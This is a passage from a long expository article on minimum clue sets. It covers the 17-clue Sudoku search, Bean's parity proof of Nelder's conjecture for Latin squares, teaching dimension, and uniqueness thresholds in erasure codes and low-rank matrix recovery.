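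A simple version of this search would find the same 16 cells many times in different orders. To prevent this, each time the program moves from one cell of a set to the next, it excludes the cell it just tried from the rest of that part of the search, because it has already covered every choice that combines that cell with the earlier clues.

### Stopping early when too few clues remain

The four-cell and six-cell sets in the example grid have no cells in common, so one clue can't be in both. If the program has chosen 15 clues and none is in either set, a 16th will leave at least one set without a clue. The program can abandon these 15 clues without trying any cell as the 16th.

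More generally, d unavoidable sets that don't overlap need at least d clues. McGuire and colleagues call their union an unavoidable set of *degree* d. After 12 clues, only four are left to place, so the program stops if five separate sets have no clue. It stops at four such sets after 13 clues, three after 14 and two after 15. The nine-cell pattern above also has degree two, even though it doesn't contain two separate unavoidable sets. Patterns of this kind played little part in the computation.

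Searching for separate sets at every step would take too long, so the program lists them before it chooses any clues, including up to 32,768 groups of four. A group of four typically covers about 30 cells, and five random clues have only about a 9% chance of missing all 30. After choosing five clues, the program therefore discards the groups already hit and continues with a much shorter list.

Lin and Wu (2011), in *An Efficient Approach to Solving the Minimum Sudoku Problem*, had the same basic idea and measured how much it helps. They tested 100 randomly chosen grids with a modified version of McGuire's original program from 2006. Without the early stopping rule, the largest level of the search averaged 14 billion partial choices of clues. With the rule, it averaged 322 million, and the time spent choosing clues fell from 577 seconds per grid to 45.

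They also found a way to use groups that are just small enough to pass the test. Suppose three clues remain to be placed and three separate unavoidable sets, A, B and C, have no clue yet. Each must contain exactly one of the remaining clues. If a fourth set without a clue overlaps C but not A or B, the clue in C must be in the overlap. Repeating this argument with other sets can reduce the choices further, and if no cell is left in one of the three sets, the program can abandon that partial choice. This reduced the largest level to 37 million partial choices and the time to 20 seconds.

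The original program needed about half an hour per grid, or roughly 300,000 years on one processor core for the whole catalogue. The final version by McGuire and colleagues averaged 3.6 seconds per grid. They ran the search from January to December 2011 on a computer cluster at the Irish Centre for High-End Computing. The search took 7.1 million core hours, or about 800 years on one core, and found no 16-clue puzzle.

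### How far the proof can be trusted

The result depends on the catalogue being complete, since a 16-clue puzzle could otherwise belong to a missing grid. To check this, McGuire and colleagues gave each type a standard form, the version that comes first in numerical order. They confirmed that every grid in the catalogue was in this form and that no grid appeared twice, so no two are of the same type. The catalogue has 5,472,730,538 grids, and Russell and Jarvis had proved that this is the number of types, so no type can be missing. Kjell Fredrik Pettersen later confirmed their count independently.

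The program was harder to test because there was no 16-clue puzzle for it to find. McGuire and colleagues therefore changed it as little as possible so that it searched for 17-clue puzzles, and ran this version on every grid known to have one. It found all the known puzzles.

They also built two checks into the program. A set wrongly listed as unavoidable could make the program discard a valid puzzle, so the program clears each set it finds and checks that the resulting puzzle has more than one solution. When the solver rejects a candidate, the program checks that the two solutions it found are valid, different and consistent with the clues. With these checks in place, an error could go unnoticed mainly in the enumeration. The team also replaced the program with a faster version five times during the year, but repeated the tests each time.

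The search doesn't produce a short certificate that others can check. Its logs record the number of hitting sets and the running time for each grid, but confirming that no hitting set is missing requires repeating the search. McGuire and colleagues published their source code, so others can inspect or run it.

Lin and Wu's team had already started its own search, using the idle time of volunteers' computers. When McGuire and colleagues announced their result on January 1, 2012, the volunteers had covered about 26.5% of the catalogue. The team continued in order to confirm the result. The search ended on September 5, 2013, after about 3,300 core-years, without finding a 16-clue puzzle (sudoku@vtaiwan, 2013). More than 4,000 people contributed.

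This second search was only partly independent. It used Fowler's catalogue and a program based on McGuire's 2006 version, so a mistake in either could have affected both results. But Lin and Wu had replaced important parts of the program. To find unavoidable sets, for example, their version clears a region such as four blocks, finds all the ways to fill it in, and records which cells change, so it doesn't rely on the list of 525 patterns. It also uses different rules for stopping early. The team tested the program on all 49,151 of Royle's puzzles.

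Lin, Wu and Wei (2013) use another algorithm to cover some of the cases. They classify 17-clue puzzles by the number of clues in the top three rows, and prove that this number is never less than three and that exactly 95 puzzles have three, all of which were already in Royle's collection. If a 16-clue puzzle had three or fewer clues in some band of three rows, we could move that band to the top and add a correct clue outside it to get one of these 95 puzzles. Removing that clue would then give the 16-clue puzzle, but nobody has found one this way. The argument doesn't cover 16-clue puzzles with at least four clues in every band.

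Earlier, a team in Graz had searched for puzzles with 11 clues and found none. It had apparently completed most of the work for 12 clues by May 2009, but the project was inactive by early 2010.

No proof checker appears to have verified the theorem. Proof checkers have since verified both the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which McGuire and colleagues mention as earlier examples of computer-assisted proofs. A similar check for Sudoku would have to cover the search of every grid in the catalogue, unless someone found a much shorter argument. Still, two full searches have given the same answer, and later research treats the question as settled. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016), a survey of algorithms, calls the result conclusive, and Eppstein's *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* takes 17 as the known minimum.

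A correct exhaustive search proves that the minimum is 17 clues, because there are only finitely many cases to check. Andrew Stuart objects on his website SudokuWiki that such a search is not really a mathematical proof, because a proof should be much shorter than a list of all the cases. His objection is more convincing as a complaint about what we learn from the search, which gives no general reason why 16 clues fail.

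### Twenty-nine puzzles where there should be 65

Even before the search, there was good evidence that 16-clue puzzles don't exist. If a grid had one, adding each of its other 65 digits in turn would give 65 different 17-clue puzzles with the same solution. But the most 17-clue puzzles anyone had found for a single grid was 29. The next four grids had 20, 14, 12 and 11, and all the others had fewer than ten.

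The grid with 29 known 17-clue puzzles had seemed the most likely to contain a 16-clue puzzle, and McGuire and colleagues originally wrote their program to search it. In 2006 they showed that it contains no 16-clue puzzle and that Royle had already found all of its 17-clue puzzles.

For other grids, the argument depends on how complete Royle's collection is. One correspondent sent him 700 puzzles, of which only 33 were new. If both collections had been random samples, Royle would already have had about 95% of all 17-clue puzzles. When the collection had around 33,000 puzzles, Russell used this reasoning to estimate a total of about 34,550. The collection later grew to 49,151, so the estimate was much too low.

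The samples were probably not random. Lin and Wu explain that people often look for new puzzles by removing a few clues from a known one and adding others. Two collectors who do this will tend to find the same puzzles, and both may miss puzzles that are very different from the known ones.

McGuire and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing one in every 5,000 grids at random and searching each completely for 17-clue puzzles. They found nine grids with at least one, compared with the 9.3 expected if the 46,294 known grids were the only ones. The agreement is reassuring, but an estimate from nine cases is imprecise and would be consistent with a true total anywhere from about 21,000 to 85,000 grids. However, the collection has grown very little since then. SudokuWiki reports 49,157 puzzles in 2018 and one more in 2021.

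Only a complete collection of 17-clue puzzles could rule out a 16-clue puzzle. Adding any one of the 65 remaining clues to a 16-clue puzzle would give a 17-clue puzzle with the same solution, so a collection could miss all 65 by missing a single solution grid. A sample of one grid in 5,000 would very probably miss that grid too. The proof therefore needed a search of the whole catalogue of grids.

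### Smaller grids

The minimum is also known for smaller Sudokus. The last column of this table gives the lower bound from the argument that at most one digit can be missing from the clues.

| Grid | Blocks | Completed grids | Fewest clues | Bound from missing digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 288 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 × 6 | 2 × 3 | 28,200,960 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 × 8 | 2 × 4 | about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 14 | 7 |
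| 9 × 9 | 3 × 3 | about 6.7 × 10²¹ | 17 | 8 |

The lower bound proved by hand is one clue below the true minimum for the smallest grid and nine below it for the ordinary 9 × 9 grid. Russell settled the 6 × 6 case in 2006 by showing that seven clues are never enough. Christoph Lass announced the answer for 8 × 8 in November 2011. He generated all the 13-clue puzzles, up to symmetry, and checked whether any had a unique solution, rather than searching every completed grid.

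McGuire and colleagues point out a pattern in these numbers. For an n × n grid, the minimum number of clues equals the number of factors in the product n × (n + 2) × (n + 4) × … needed to exceed the number of completed grids. For n = 4, three factors give 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, which is less than the 288 completed grids, and a fourth brings the product to 1,920, so the minimum is four. The pattern holds for all four sizes, though only narrowly for 8 × 8, where the product of the first 13 factors is 2% below the number of grids. McGuire and colleagues do not explain the pattern, and it may be a coincidence.

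## The smallest clue sets of Latin squares, and why most squares need far more

In a Latin square of *order* n, each of n symbols appears once in every row and column. A completed Sudoku is a Latin square of order 9 with an extra rule about blocks. Finding the minimum number of clues for 9×9 Sudoku took a search through 5.5 billion grids, but a short proof from October 2026 gives the minimum for Latin squares of every order. It is ⌊n²/4⌋, or n²/4 rounded down. For order 9 this is 20 clues, three more than for Sudoku, where the blocks help to determine the digits.

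This minimum applies to the easiest square of each order. Most large squares need clues in nearly every cell.

### Latin trades

Where two Latin squares of the same order differ, the entries of the first form a *Latin trade*. Replacing them with the second square's entries leaves every row and column with the same symbols. Trades are the counterpart of unavoidable sets in Sudoku, so a defining set must include at least one entry from every trade in its square.

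The smallest trade is an *intercalate*, which consists of four cells that form the corners of a rectangle and hold only two symbols. Any two complete rows also form a trade, because we can swap them. A defining set can therefore leave at most one row empty, so it needs at least n − 1 clues.

Some squares have enough separate trades to give a much better bound. In the *cyclic square* of order n, with rows, columns and symbols numbered from 0, the entry in row r and column c is r + c, or r + c − n if the sum is n or more. This is the cyclic square of order 4:

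```
0  1  2  3
1  2  3  0
2  3  0  1
3  0  1  2
```

The cells where the first and third rows cross the first and third columns form an intercalate of 0s and 2s. The whole square splits into four such intercalates, so it needs at least four clues. *Defining sets which intersect each Latin trade at least twice* (Bean and Cavenagh, 2026) uses the same division for every even n, which gives n²/4 separate intercalates and a minimum of n²/4 clues. But a cyclic square of odd order has no intercalates, and other squares may not split completely into them.

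### Nelder's conjecture

In 1979 John Nelder suggested to Jennifer Seberry that no Latin square of order n has a critical set with fewer than ⌊n²/4⌋ clues. Ebadollah Mahmoodian later made the same conjecture independently, as did John Bate and John van Rees. Computer searches confirmed it for small orders, the largest being 8. Bean's *The size of the smallest uniquely completable set* examined one square from each of the 283,657 classes of order 8 and showed that none has a defining set with fewer than 16 clues.

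Bounds for all orders were much weaker. According to Hatami and Qian, the first bound that grew faster than n came only in 2007. They proved the first bound proportional to n², showing that every defining set has at least n²/10⁴ clues if n is large enough.

Their proof takes fewer clues than this from a square L and constructs a different square that also fits them. They first complete the few rows, columns and symbols that already have many clues by copying entries from L. They then fill an empty cell with a symbol different from the one in L and show that the rest can still be completed. To show this, they represent each entry as a triangle joining a row, a column and a symbol, and use a theorem about dividing graphs into triangles.

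The constant is so small that, even if the theorem applied to every n, the bound of n − 1 clues from swapping rows would be stronger for orders up to about 10,000. A well-known conjecture about Latin squares, if true, would improve the constant to 1/128, which is still far below 1/4.

Bate and van Rees had proved the full bound in 1999, but only for cases where the square can be completed from its clues by simple elimination, filling in a cell whenever its row and column together contain all the other symbols. Some defining sets require more complicated reasoning.

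### Proving that the number of completions is even

Bean proved the conjecture in October 2026 without looking for trades. The proof shows that any set of fewer than ⌊n²/4⌋ clues has an even number of completions. If the clues come from a Latin square, that number is at least one, so it must be at least two.

Bean's first example is a square of order 3 with a single clue:

```
0  ·  ·
·  ·  ·
·  ·  ·
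```

It has four completions, but we can show that the number is even without listing them.

We begin by filling in each row separately, ignoring the columns. Let the *tag* x₁₂ mean "put symbol 2 in column 1", and similarly for the other eight combinations of a column and a symbol. The top row can become 0 1 2 or 0 2 1, so we describe it by the expression

U = x₁₁x₂₂ + x₁₂x₂₁.

Each of the other two rows can be filled in six ways, so each has an expression H with six terms. Multiplying out U × H × H gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 products, one for each way of filling in all three rows.

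Most of these break the column rule. In a valid completion, every column contains every symbol exactly once. The clue already puts 0 in column 0, so the new entries must use each of the other eight tags once. The number of completions is therefore the number of times that the product

V = x₀₁x₀₂x₁₀x₁₁x₁₂x₂₀x₂₁x₂₂

appears among the 72.

We only need to know whether this number is even, so we can use two rules to simplify the calculation:

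1. Cancel any two identical products.
2. Discard any product that contains the same tag twice, because it puts a symbol in the same column twice.

Neither rule changes whether V appears an even or odd number of times. Together they turn the square of many expressions into zero. For example,

U² = (x₁₁x₂₂)² + (x₁₂x₂₁)² + 2x₁₁x₂₂x₁₂x₂₁.

The first two terms repeat tags, and the two copies of the last product cancel. The same happens for any expression in which every term contains at least one tag.

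### The dummy entry

If every product had to use some entry twice, everything would cancel and the number of completions would be even. But the eight new entries come from a table of nine tags, so none of them has to repeat. Bean makes the table smaller by first replacing x₀₀ with p = 1 + x₀₀:

```
 p   x₀₁  x₀₂
x₁₀  x₁₁  x₁₂
x₂₀  x₂₁  x₂₂
```

The added 1 is a *dummy entry*. We form the three row expressions from this new table as before. A product that uses the dummy has at most seven tags, so it can't be V, which has eight. The number of times V appears therefore stays the same.

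The dummy is useful because p² = 1 + 2x₀₀ + x₀₀², which the two rules reduce to 1. This lets us clear the rest of the first row and column, much as one eliminates a variable from a system of equations. For example, adding x₁₀p times the top row to the second row turns x₁₀ into x₁₀ + x₁₀p² = x₁₀ + x₁₀ = 0.

We also have to check how these additions change the row expressions. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the expression is ad + bc. Adding e times the first row to the second gives ad + bc + 2eab, and the 2eab cancels. An expression that uses only part of a larger table, like U, can gain new terms, but each new term contains as many table entries as the original terms.

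After the clearing, p is alone in its row and column, and a 2 × 2 table remains. One entry of the table is x₁₁ + x₁₀px₀₁, and the other three have the same form. Every term in these entries contains a tag, so each entry squares to zero.

The three row expressions used 2, 3 and 3 entries from the original table. Removing p reduces each of these numbers by at most one, so every product still uses at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 entries from the 2 × 2 table. That table has only four positions, so each product must use one of them twice. The products therefore all cancel, and the number of completions is even.

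With a second clue, a 1 in the bottom right corner, the rows take 2, 3 and 2 entries. At least 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 of these must come from the four positions, so no entry has to repeat. These two clues have exactly one completion.

### The count for every order

For a square of order n with m clues, we can add k dummies, all in different rows and columns of the table, and remove them one at a time. The table that remains has (n − k)² positions. The square has n² − m empty cells, and each of its n rows loses at most k entries, so every product needs at least n² − m − nk entries from the smaller table. Some entry must repeat if

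n² − m − nk > (n − k)²,

which simplifies to

m < k(n − k).

The right-hand side is largest when k is half of n, rounded down, and it then equals ⌊n²/4⌋.

For order 7 the threshold is 12. With 11 clues and three dummies, each product would need at least 49 − 11 − 21 = 17 entries, but the table has only 16 positions. One of Bean's examples has 11 clues, with one or two in each row and column. It has 47,272 completions by computer count.

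Bean had posed this statement about even numbers in a list of open problems published in 2005. AI systems produced much of the proof and the text. On October 11, 2026, Bean gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, five background papers and asked it to prove the conjecture, or at least a special case or a better bound. After many rounds of prompts and feedback, Codex produced an algebraic proof that relied on a theorem from another field. Bean asked for a proof without these methods, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the argument with dummy entries. Claude also checked every possible arrangement of ⌊n²/4⌋ − 1 clues for orders 3, 4 and 5. The paper is dated October 13.

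### Two triangles that reach the minimum

Mathematicians had known since the late 1970s that ⌊n²/4⌋ clues can be enough. The standard example consists of two triangles in opposite corners of the cyclic square. For order 5 they contain six clues:

```
0  1  ·  ·  ·
1  ·  ·  ·  ·
·  ·  ·  ·  ·
·  ·  ·  ·  2
·  ·  ·  2  3
```

We can fill in the rest one row at a time, working from right to left. The top right cell has 0 and 1 in its row and 2 and 3 in its column, so it must be 4. The cell to its left then has 0, 1 and 4 in its row and 2 in its column, so it must be 3, and the last empty cell in the row is 2. In the second row, the rightmost cell has 1 in its row and 4, 2 and 3 in its column, so it must be 0. The same order works for the whole square, and for cyclic squares of every size.

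In *Minimal and near-minimal critical sets in back-circulant latin squares*, Bate and van Rees (2003) conjectured that for orders above 4 this is essentially the only arrangement with so few clues in a cyclic square. They confirmed this for orders up to 12, except 11. Another conjecture is that no other kind of Latin square reaches the minimum. Bean's proof doesn't settle either conjecture.

A smallest defining set allows more than one completion if it loses any clue. Bean and Cavenagh therefore study defining sets that still work after the loss of any k − 1 clues, which must include at least k cells of every trade. For even n, the cyclic square splits into four separate defining sets of n²/4 clues each. Two of them together still determine the square after the loss of any one clue, since at least one of the two remains complete. No smaller set can do this, because the square contains n²/4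 separate intercalates and the set needs two clues in each. Protecting against one lost clue therefore doubles the minimum for these squares, but for the cyclic square of order 5 it raises the minimum only from six to nine.

### Most large squares need nearly every cell

Small Latin squares of the same order don't differ much in how many clues they need. In Bean's 2001 census of all critical sets up to order 6, the minimum is 4 or 5 clues for squares of order 4 and 6 or 7 for order 5. For order 6 it ranges from 9 to 12, which is at most a third of the cells.

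Even when a small defining set exists, it may be hard to find by removing redundant clues. The cyclic square of order 6 has about 5.8 million critical sets. Only 72 of these have nine clues, while 63% have 13.

Nicholas Cavenagh conjectured in 2003 that no Latin square needs clues in more than half of its cells. This agrees with the census, but Ghandehari and colleagues proved that it is false for large squares. Some squares of order n need at least

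n² − (e + o(1))n^(5/3)

clues, where e is about 2.718 and o(1) is a quantity that approaches zero as n grows. If we ignore the o(1), the bound exceeds half the cells once n is above about 160. For n = 1,000,000 it is about 97% of them, although the easiest square of that size needs only 25%. A version of the argument by Hatami and Qian implies that such squares are typical. For large n, fewer than one square in n² can be determined by fewer clues than a bound of this form.

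Ghandehari and colleagues also show that some cells can always be left blank. They go through the cells in random order, skip an entry if the earlier entries in its row and column already rule out every other symbol, and keep the rest as clues. These clues form a defining set because anyone who follows the same order can work out the skipped entries.

Suppose a share x of the cells comes before a given cell. Each other symbol appears once elsewhere in its row and once elsewhere in its column, and the chance that neither of these entries has come up yet is (1 − x)². All n − 1 other symbols must have come up before we can skip the cell, which has probability

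(1 − (1 − x)²)ⁿ⁻¹.

Averaging over x gives a blank fraction of roughly 0.89/√n. Every 100 × 100 Latin square therefore has a defining set with fewer than 9,115 clues, which leaves about 9% of its cells blank. The smallest defining set for any square of that size has only 2,500 clues.

### The same count for Sudoku

Eppstein and Zhang use the counting bound to prove a similar result for large Sudoku grids. Let s be the length of a side, so that an ordinary grid has s = 9 and the next size has s = 16. A theorem of Peter Keevash gives the number of completed grids as approximately

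(s/e³)^(s²).

The rules for rows, columns and blocks reduce the effective number of choices for each of the s² cells from s to s/e³, a factor of only e³, or about 20. When s is very large, this barely changes the amount of information in a cell, so a clue can provide only slightly more than one cell's worth.

To make this precise, we can apply the counting bound, using the fact that there are at most 2^(s²) ways to choose the cells. If m clues are enough for more than a fraction 1/2^(s²) of the grids, then

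2^(s²) × s^m > (s/e³)^(s²) / 2^(s²).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives approximately

m > s² (1 − 4.39/ln s),

where 4.39 is ln(4e³). All but a tiny fraction of the grids therefore need clues in all but a share of about 4.39/ln s of their cells. This share goes to zero as s grows, but very slowly. The formula gives 52% of the cells for s = 10,000 and 68% for s = 1,000,000. It says nothing about grids with sides of 80 or less.

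For Latin squares, the rules reduce the choices per cell by a factor of e² instead of e³, and the same count gives about 75% for order 1,000,000. Ghandehari and colleagues get a bound of 97% because they count only clue lists that obey the rules.

As with Latin squares, clues in a quarter of the cells are enough to determine some large Sudoku grids, but most need clues in nearly all their cells. Eppstein and Zhang cite a construction that gives, for any size s × s, a grid determined by s²/4 clues, rounded down.

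### Ordinary Sudoku grids that need 18 clues

Counting is of little use for ordinary 9 × 9 grids, but Eppstein and Zhang construct many for which it is easy to prove that 17 clues are too few. Here is one:

```
1 3 2 | 4 6 5 | 7 9 8
4 6 5 | 7 9 8 | 1 3 2
7 9 8 | 1 3 2 | 4 6 5
------+-------+------
3 2 1 | 6 5 4 | 9 8 7
6 5 4 | 9 8 7 | 3 2 1
9 8 7 | 3 2 1 | 6 5 4
------+-------+------
2 1 3 | 5 4 6 | 8 7 9
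5 4 6 | 8 7 9 | 2 1 3
8 7 9 | 2 1 3 | 5 4 6
```

In the first three columns, the digits 1, 2 and 3 fill rows 1, 4 and 7. These nine cells form a 3 × 3 Latin square and, like the nine-cell pattern that McGuire and colleagues describe, they need at least two clues. With fewer, we could swap two of the digits without changing any clue. The whole grid consists of nine separate squares like this, so it needs at least 18 clues.

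Other examples come from dividing the nine digits into three groups of three and giving each group one row in every block. Within each set of three columns, each group then forms a 3 × 3 Latin square. Eppstein and Zhang count about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ such grids, roughly one in 2.7 million completed grids.

McGuire and colleagues' search of a random sample suggests that nearly all grids need at least 18 clues, but this construction gives a proof that readers can check by hand.

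It also works for larger grids. This 4 × 4 Latin square needs five clues:

```
1  2  3  4
3  4  1  2
2  1  4  3
4  3  2  1
```

Packing 16 copies into a 16 × 16 Sudoku, with different groups of digits, gives a grid that needs at least 80 clues. The conjectured minimum for Sudokus of that size is 56.

### Teaching dimension

Learning theory has a contrast like the one between easy and hard squares. Suppose a teacher and a pupil both know a list of possible *concepts*, each of which assigns yes or no to every question in a fixed set, but only the teacher knows which concept is correct. The teacher chooses some questions and reveals their answers. These form a *teaching set* if exactly one concept on the list fits them.

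Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a list of concepts as the number of answers a teacher needs to identify the hardest concept when the teacher chooses the best questions. For an infinite list, this number may not exist. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) mentions an infinite list in which no concept has a finite teaching set.

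For a Latin square, each question asks whether a particular cell contains a particular symbol, and a clue is a "yes" answer. A "no" answer is never more useful than the clue for the same cell, so a smallest teaching set never needs one. The smallest critical set of a square is therefore also its smallest teaching set. For order 6, the easiest square needs nine clues and the hardest needs 12, so the teaching dimension is 12. Bean's theorem gives the *minimum teaching dimension*, the number of clues the easiest square needs, for every order.

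Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any pupil who chooses a concept that fits them. Without this rule, the teacher and pupil could agree on a code beforehand. There are 12 Latin squares of order 3, and under the rule each needs two clues. But each square contains nine clues, and each clue fits only four squares, so the teacher could assign a different clue to every square. A pupil who knew this code could identify any square from a single clue.

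A single difficult concept can cause a high teaching dimension. With the n boxes of which at most one holds a coin, only the case where all are empty needs more than one answer. Similarly, Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is one less than the number of concepts, there is a concept whose removal reduces the teaching dimension to one.

Some large Latin squares need many clues even after the easily identified ones are ruled out. Hatami and Qian start with all n × n Latin squares, choose a number k, and remove any square that k clues can distinguish from all the other remaining squares. Each removal can make other squares easier to identify, so they repeat the process until no more can be removed. Once a set of k clues has been used to remove a square, no remaining square fits those clues, so each removal needs a different set. For k up to about n² − en^(5/3), there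 are fewer such sets than Latin squares, so some squares remain. Each of these needs more than k clues to distinguish it from the other remaining squares.

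## How suddenly uniqueness appears as random facts are added

Suppose we reveal the cells of a completed puzzle one at a time, in random order. At first many solutions fit the revealed cells, but eventually only the true one does. Revealing more cells can't add solutions, so the solution stays unique from then on. Mathematicians call a property *monotone* if, like uniqueness here, it is never lost as facts are added.

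If we know each cell independently with probability p, the chance of a unique completion rises from 0 to 1 as p does. For many structures, most of this rise happens within a narrow range of p.

### Why there is always a threshold

Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved that every monotone property has a *threshold*, a value of p such that the property almost always fails when p is much smaller and almost always holds when p is much larger. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) gives a short proof that works for any constraints.

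Let p* be the value of p at which the chance of a unique completion is 50%. If we combine seven independent random sets of anchors, each drawn with p = p*, the chance that none of the seven is enough by itself is 1/2⁷, or less than 1%. The combined set contains each cell with probability at most 7p*, so at p = 7p* the chance of a unique completion is over 99%. Krivelevich and Benbenishty (2026), in *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, use the same argument in the other direction. If the chance at p*/69 were 1% or more, combining 69 sets drawn at p*/69 would show that the chance at p* is over 50%, which contradicts the definition of p*.

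This argument locates the change only to within a factor of several hundred. If p* is 1/2, its upper half gives no information, because 7p* is greater than 1.

A threshold is *sharp* if the range of p in which the outcome is uncertain becomes negligible compared with p* as the problem grows, as it does for the connectedness of a random graph. Otherwise the threshold is *coarse*. For example, if exactly one of n boxes holds a coin and we open each box with probability p, we find the coin with probability p, so the chance rises steadily with p however many boxes there are.

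The property in that example depends on one box, which Perkins explains is typical of coarse thresholds. By a theorem of Ehud Friedgut and later extensions, a threshold is coarse only if the property depends mainly on a few cells or on whether some small pattern is present. Symmetry can rule this out. *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* (2018) states that a large problem has a sharp threshold if p* stays away from 0 and 1 and the symmetries of the property can move any cell to any other.

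### Random known bits of a codeword

In a *parity-check code*, the unknowns are bits, and each constraint, or *check*, requires a certain group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. A *codeword* is an assignment that satisfies every check. *Maxwell Construction*, by Méasson, Montanari and Urbanke, studies what happens when a channel erases each bit of a codeword at random, leaving the surviving bits as the anchors.

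The main example is the *(3,6)-regular* family, in which every bit belongs to three checks and every check contains six bits, but the connections are otherwise random. A code with 10,000 bits therefore has 5,000 checks. These leave about 5,000 degrees of freedom, so at least 50% of the bits must be known.

At exactly 50% there are 5,000 blank bits and 5,000 checks, which looks like enough. But a check contains only known bits with probability 1/2⁶, so about 78 of the checks give no information about the blanks. If ε is the share of blank bits, the number of useful checks is at least the number of blanks only when

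½(1 − (1 − ε)⁶) ≥ ε.

This requires ε to be at most about 49.1%, so at least 50.9% of the bits must be known. Some of the remaining checks are redundant in less obvious ways. To account for them, Méasson and colleagues first fill in every bit that can be deduced step by step from the known ones, then compare how many blanks and checks remain. They find that in long codes uniqueness appears at ε ≈ 48.8%, when about 51.2% of the bits are known.

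At the threshold, a slight increase in the number of known bits reduces the share of blank bits that the anchors leave undetermined from about 83% to a vanishing fraction.

The extra 1.2% comes from redundant bits. When we reveal the bits one at a time, each new bit uses up one degree of freedom unless the earlier bits already determine it. About 120 of the first 5,120 bits are redundant in this way, so it takes 5,120 bits to use up all 5,000 degrees of freedom. Averaged over the whole process, the probability that a new bit is still undetermined equals the number of degrees of freedom per bit. This is a version of the *Area Theorem*.

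The same theorem shows when the counting limit is exact. If almost every new bit is undetermined before a sudden change, and almost none afterwards, the change must come when the number of known bits equals the number of degrees of freedom. Kudekar, Kumar and colleagues (2016) use this argument in *Reed-Muller Codes Achieve Capacity on Erasure Channels* for codes whose symmetries can move any pair of bits to any other pair. The symmetry makes the change sudden, and the Area Theorem gives its position. For such codes with half as many degrees of freedom as bits, the change comes when exactly 50% of the bits are known.

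### Bits that are determined but hard to find

The simplest way to fill in the blanks is *propagation*. Whenever a check has only one blank bit, the other bits in the check determine that bit, and filling it in may leave another check with only one blank.

Propagation can get stuck even when there is only one solution. Suppose a, b and c are blank bits, and a + b, b + c and a + b + c must all be even. Each sum contains at least two blanks, so propagation can't start. But the first two conditions make all three bits equal, and the third then makes them all 0.

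A calculation called *density evolution* shows when propagation succeeds in a long (3,6) code. Let x be the probability that a bit is still blank when we ignore what one of its three checks could tell us about it. A check can supply the value of a bit if its other five bits are known, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. A bit therefore stays blank if the channel erased it and neither of its other two checks can supply it. This gives the new value of x after each round:

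x → ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

We can multiply the probabilities because short loops are rare in a long random code, so the checks are nearly independent.

x starts at ε. With 40% of the bits blank, x falls from 0.40 to 0.34, 0.31 and 0.28, and eventually to zero. With 45% blank, it falls from 0.45 to 0.41, 0.39 and 0.37, but then settles at about 0.36.

To find where the behaviour changes, we look for values at which x stops moving. These satisfy

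ε = x / (1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.4294, at x ≈ 0.26. If ε is smaller than this, x can stop only at zero, and propagation fills in nearly every bit. Propagation therefore needs about 57.1% of the bits to be known.

When between 51.2% and 57.1% of the bits are known, they determine almost all the others, but propagation doesn't find most of them. If 5,500 of 10,000 bits are known, propagation fills in about 1,340 of the 4,500 blanks and then stops. About 3,160 blanks remain, in about 3,450 checks that each contain at least two of them. These checks determine nearly all the remaining bits, but only when many checks are solved together.

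Méasson and colleagues describe a method that guesses when propagation stops. It picks a blank bit, tries both values in separate copies, and discards any copy that reaches a contradiction. Each guess doubles the number of copies, and near the uniqueness threshold, a code with 10,000 bits needs about 425 guesses before contradictions start to reduce that number. Because the checks are linear equations, elimination can solve them without this doubling, but it has to handle thousands of equations at once.

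A different arrangement of the checks can nearly remove the gap. *Threshold Saturation via Spatial Coupling* (2010) describes codes made by linking several (3,6) codes in a chain. Propagation then works with up to about 48.8% of the bits blank, which is almost the original code's uniqueness threshold.

### Linear measurements of a low-rank matrix

An anchor for a matrix can be a single entry or a weighted sum of all the entries, with weights chosen at random. Each such *linear measurement* contains information about every row, so these measurements don't need the extra logarithmic factor that random entries require to avoid missing a row.

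A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank five needs at least 9,975 measurements, one for each degree of freedom. With fewer, almost every such matrix shares its measurements with infinitely many others of rank five. With exactly 9,975, typically only finitely many matrices fit, and one more measurement can rule out all but the true one. Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011) prove in *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery* that 9,976 random measurements identify the matrix with probability one, provided it is fixed before the measurements are chosen. Going from 9,974 to 9,976 measurements therefore raises the chance of success from zero to one.

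The same 9,976 measurements may still fail for some exceptional matrices. If two different matrices of rank r have the same measurements, their difference has rank at most 2r, and all its measurements are zero. Measurements therefore identify *every* matrix of rank r only if no such nonzero difference exists. The matrices of rank 2r have 4r(n − r) degrees of freedom, and Eldar and colleagues show that this many random measurements are enough. In our example that is 19,900, almost twice as many as for a single matrix.

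Xu (2025), in *Signal Recovery on Algebraic Varieties Using Linear Samples*, reports that 4r(n − r) is the minimum number of measurements for complex matrices when r is at most n/2. For real matrices, the formula gives the minimum for some sizes, such as n = 2ᵏ + r, but not all. For real 4 × 4 matrices of rank one, it gives 12, but a random computer search found 11 measurements that identify every such matrix. Xu lists the general real case as an open problem, and the known exact cases don't include n = 1,000 with r = 5.

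Finding the matrix by minimizing the nuclear norm takes more measurements than uniqueness requires. According to Eldar and colleagues, 6nr − 3r² random measurements (29,925 here) are enough to recover a given matrix this way. They also cite simulations suggesting that about 4nr − 2r² (19,950) are needed.

*Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) explains where the change happens. Nuclear norm minimization fails if moving from the true matrix in some direction lowers the norm without affecting any measurement. The directions that lower the norm form a cone, and the *statistical dimension* of this cone measures its size much as ordinary dimension measures the size of a flat space. Recovery changes from very unlikely to very likely when the number of measurements passes this value.

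A standard estimate of the statistical dimension is the smallest value, over all τ ≥ 0, of

r(2n − r) + rτ² + S(τ).

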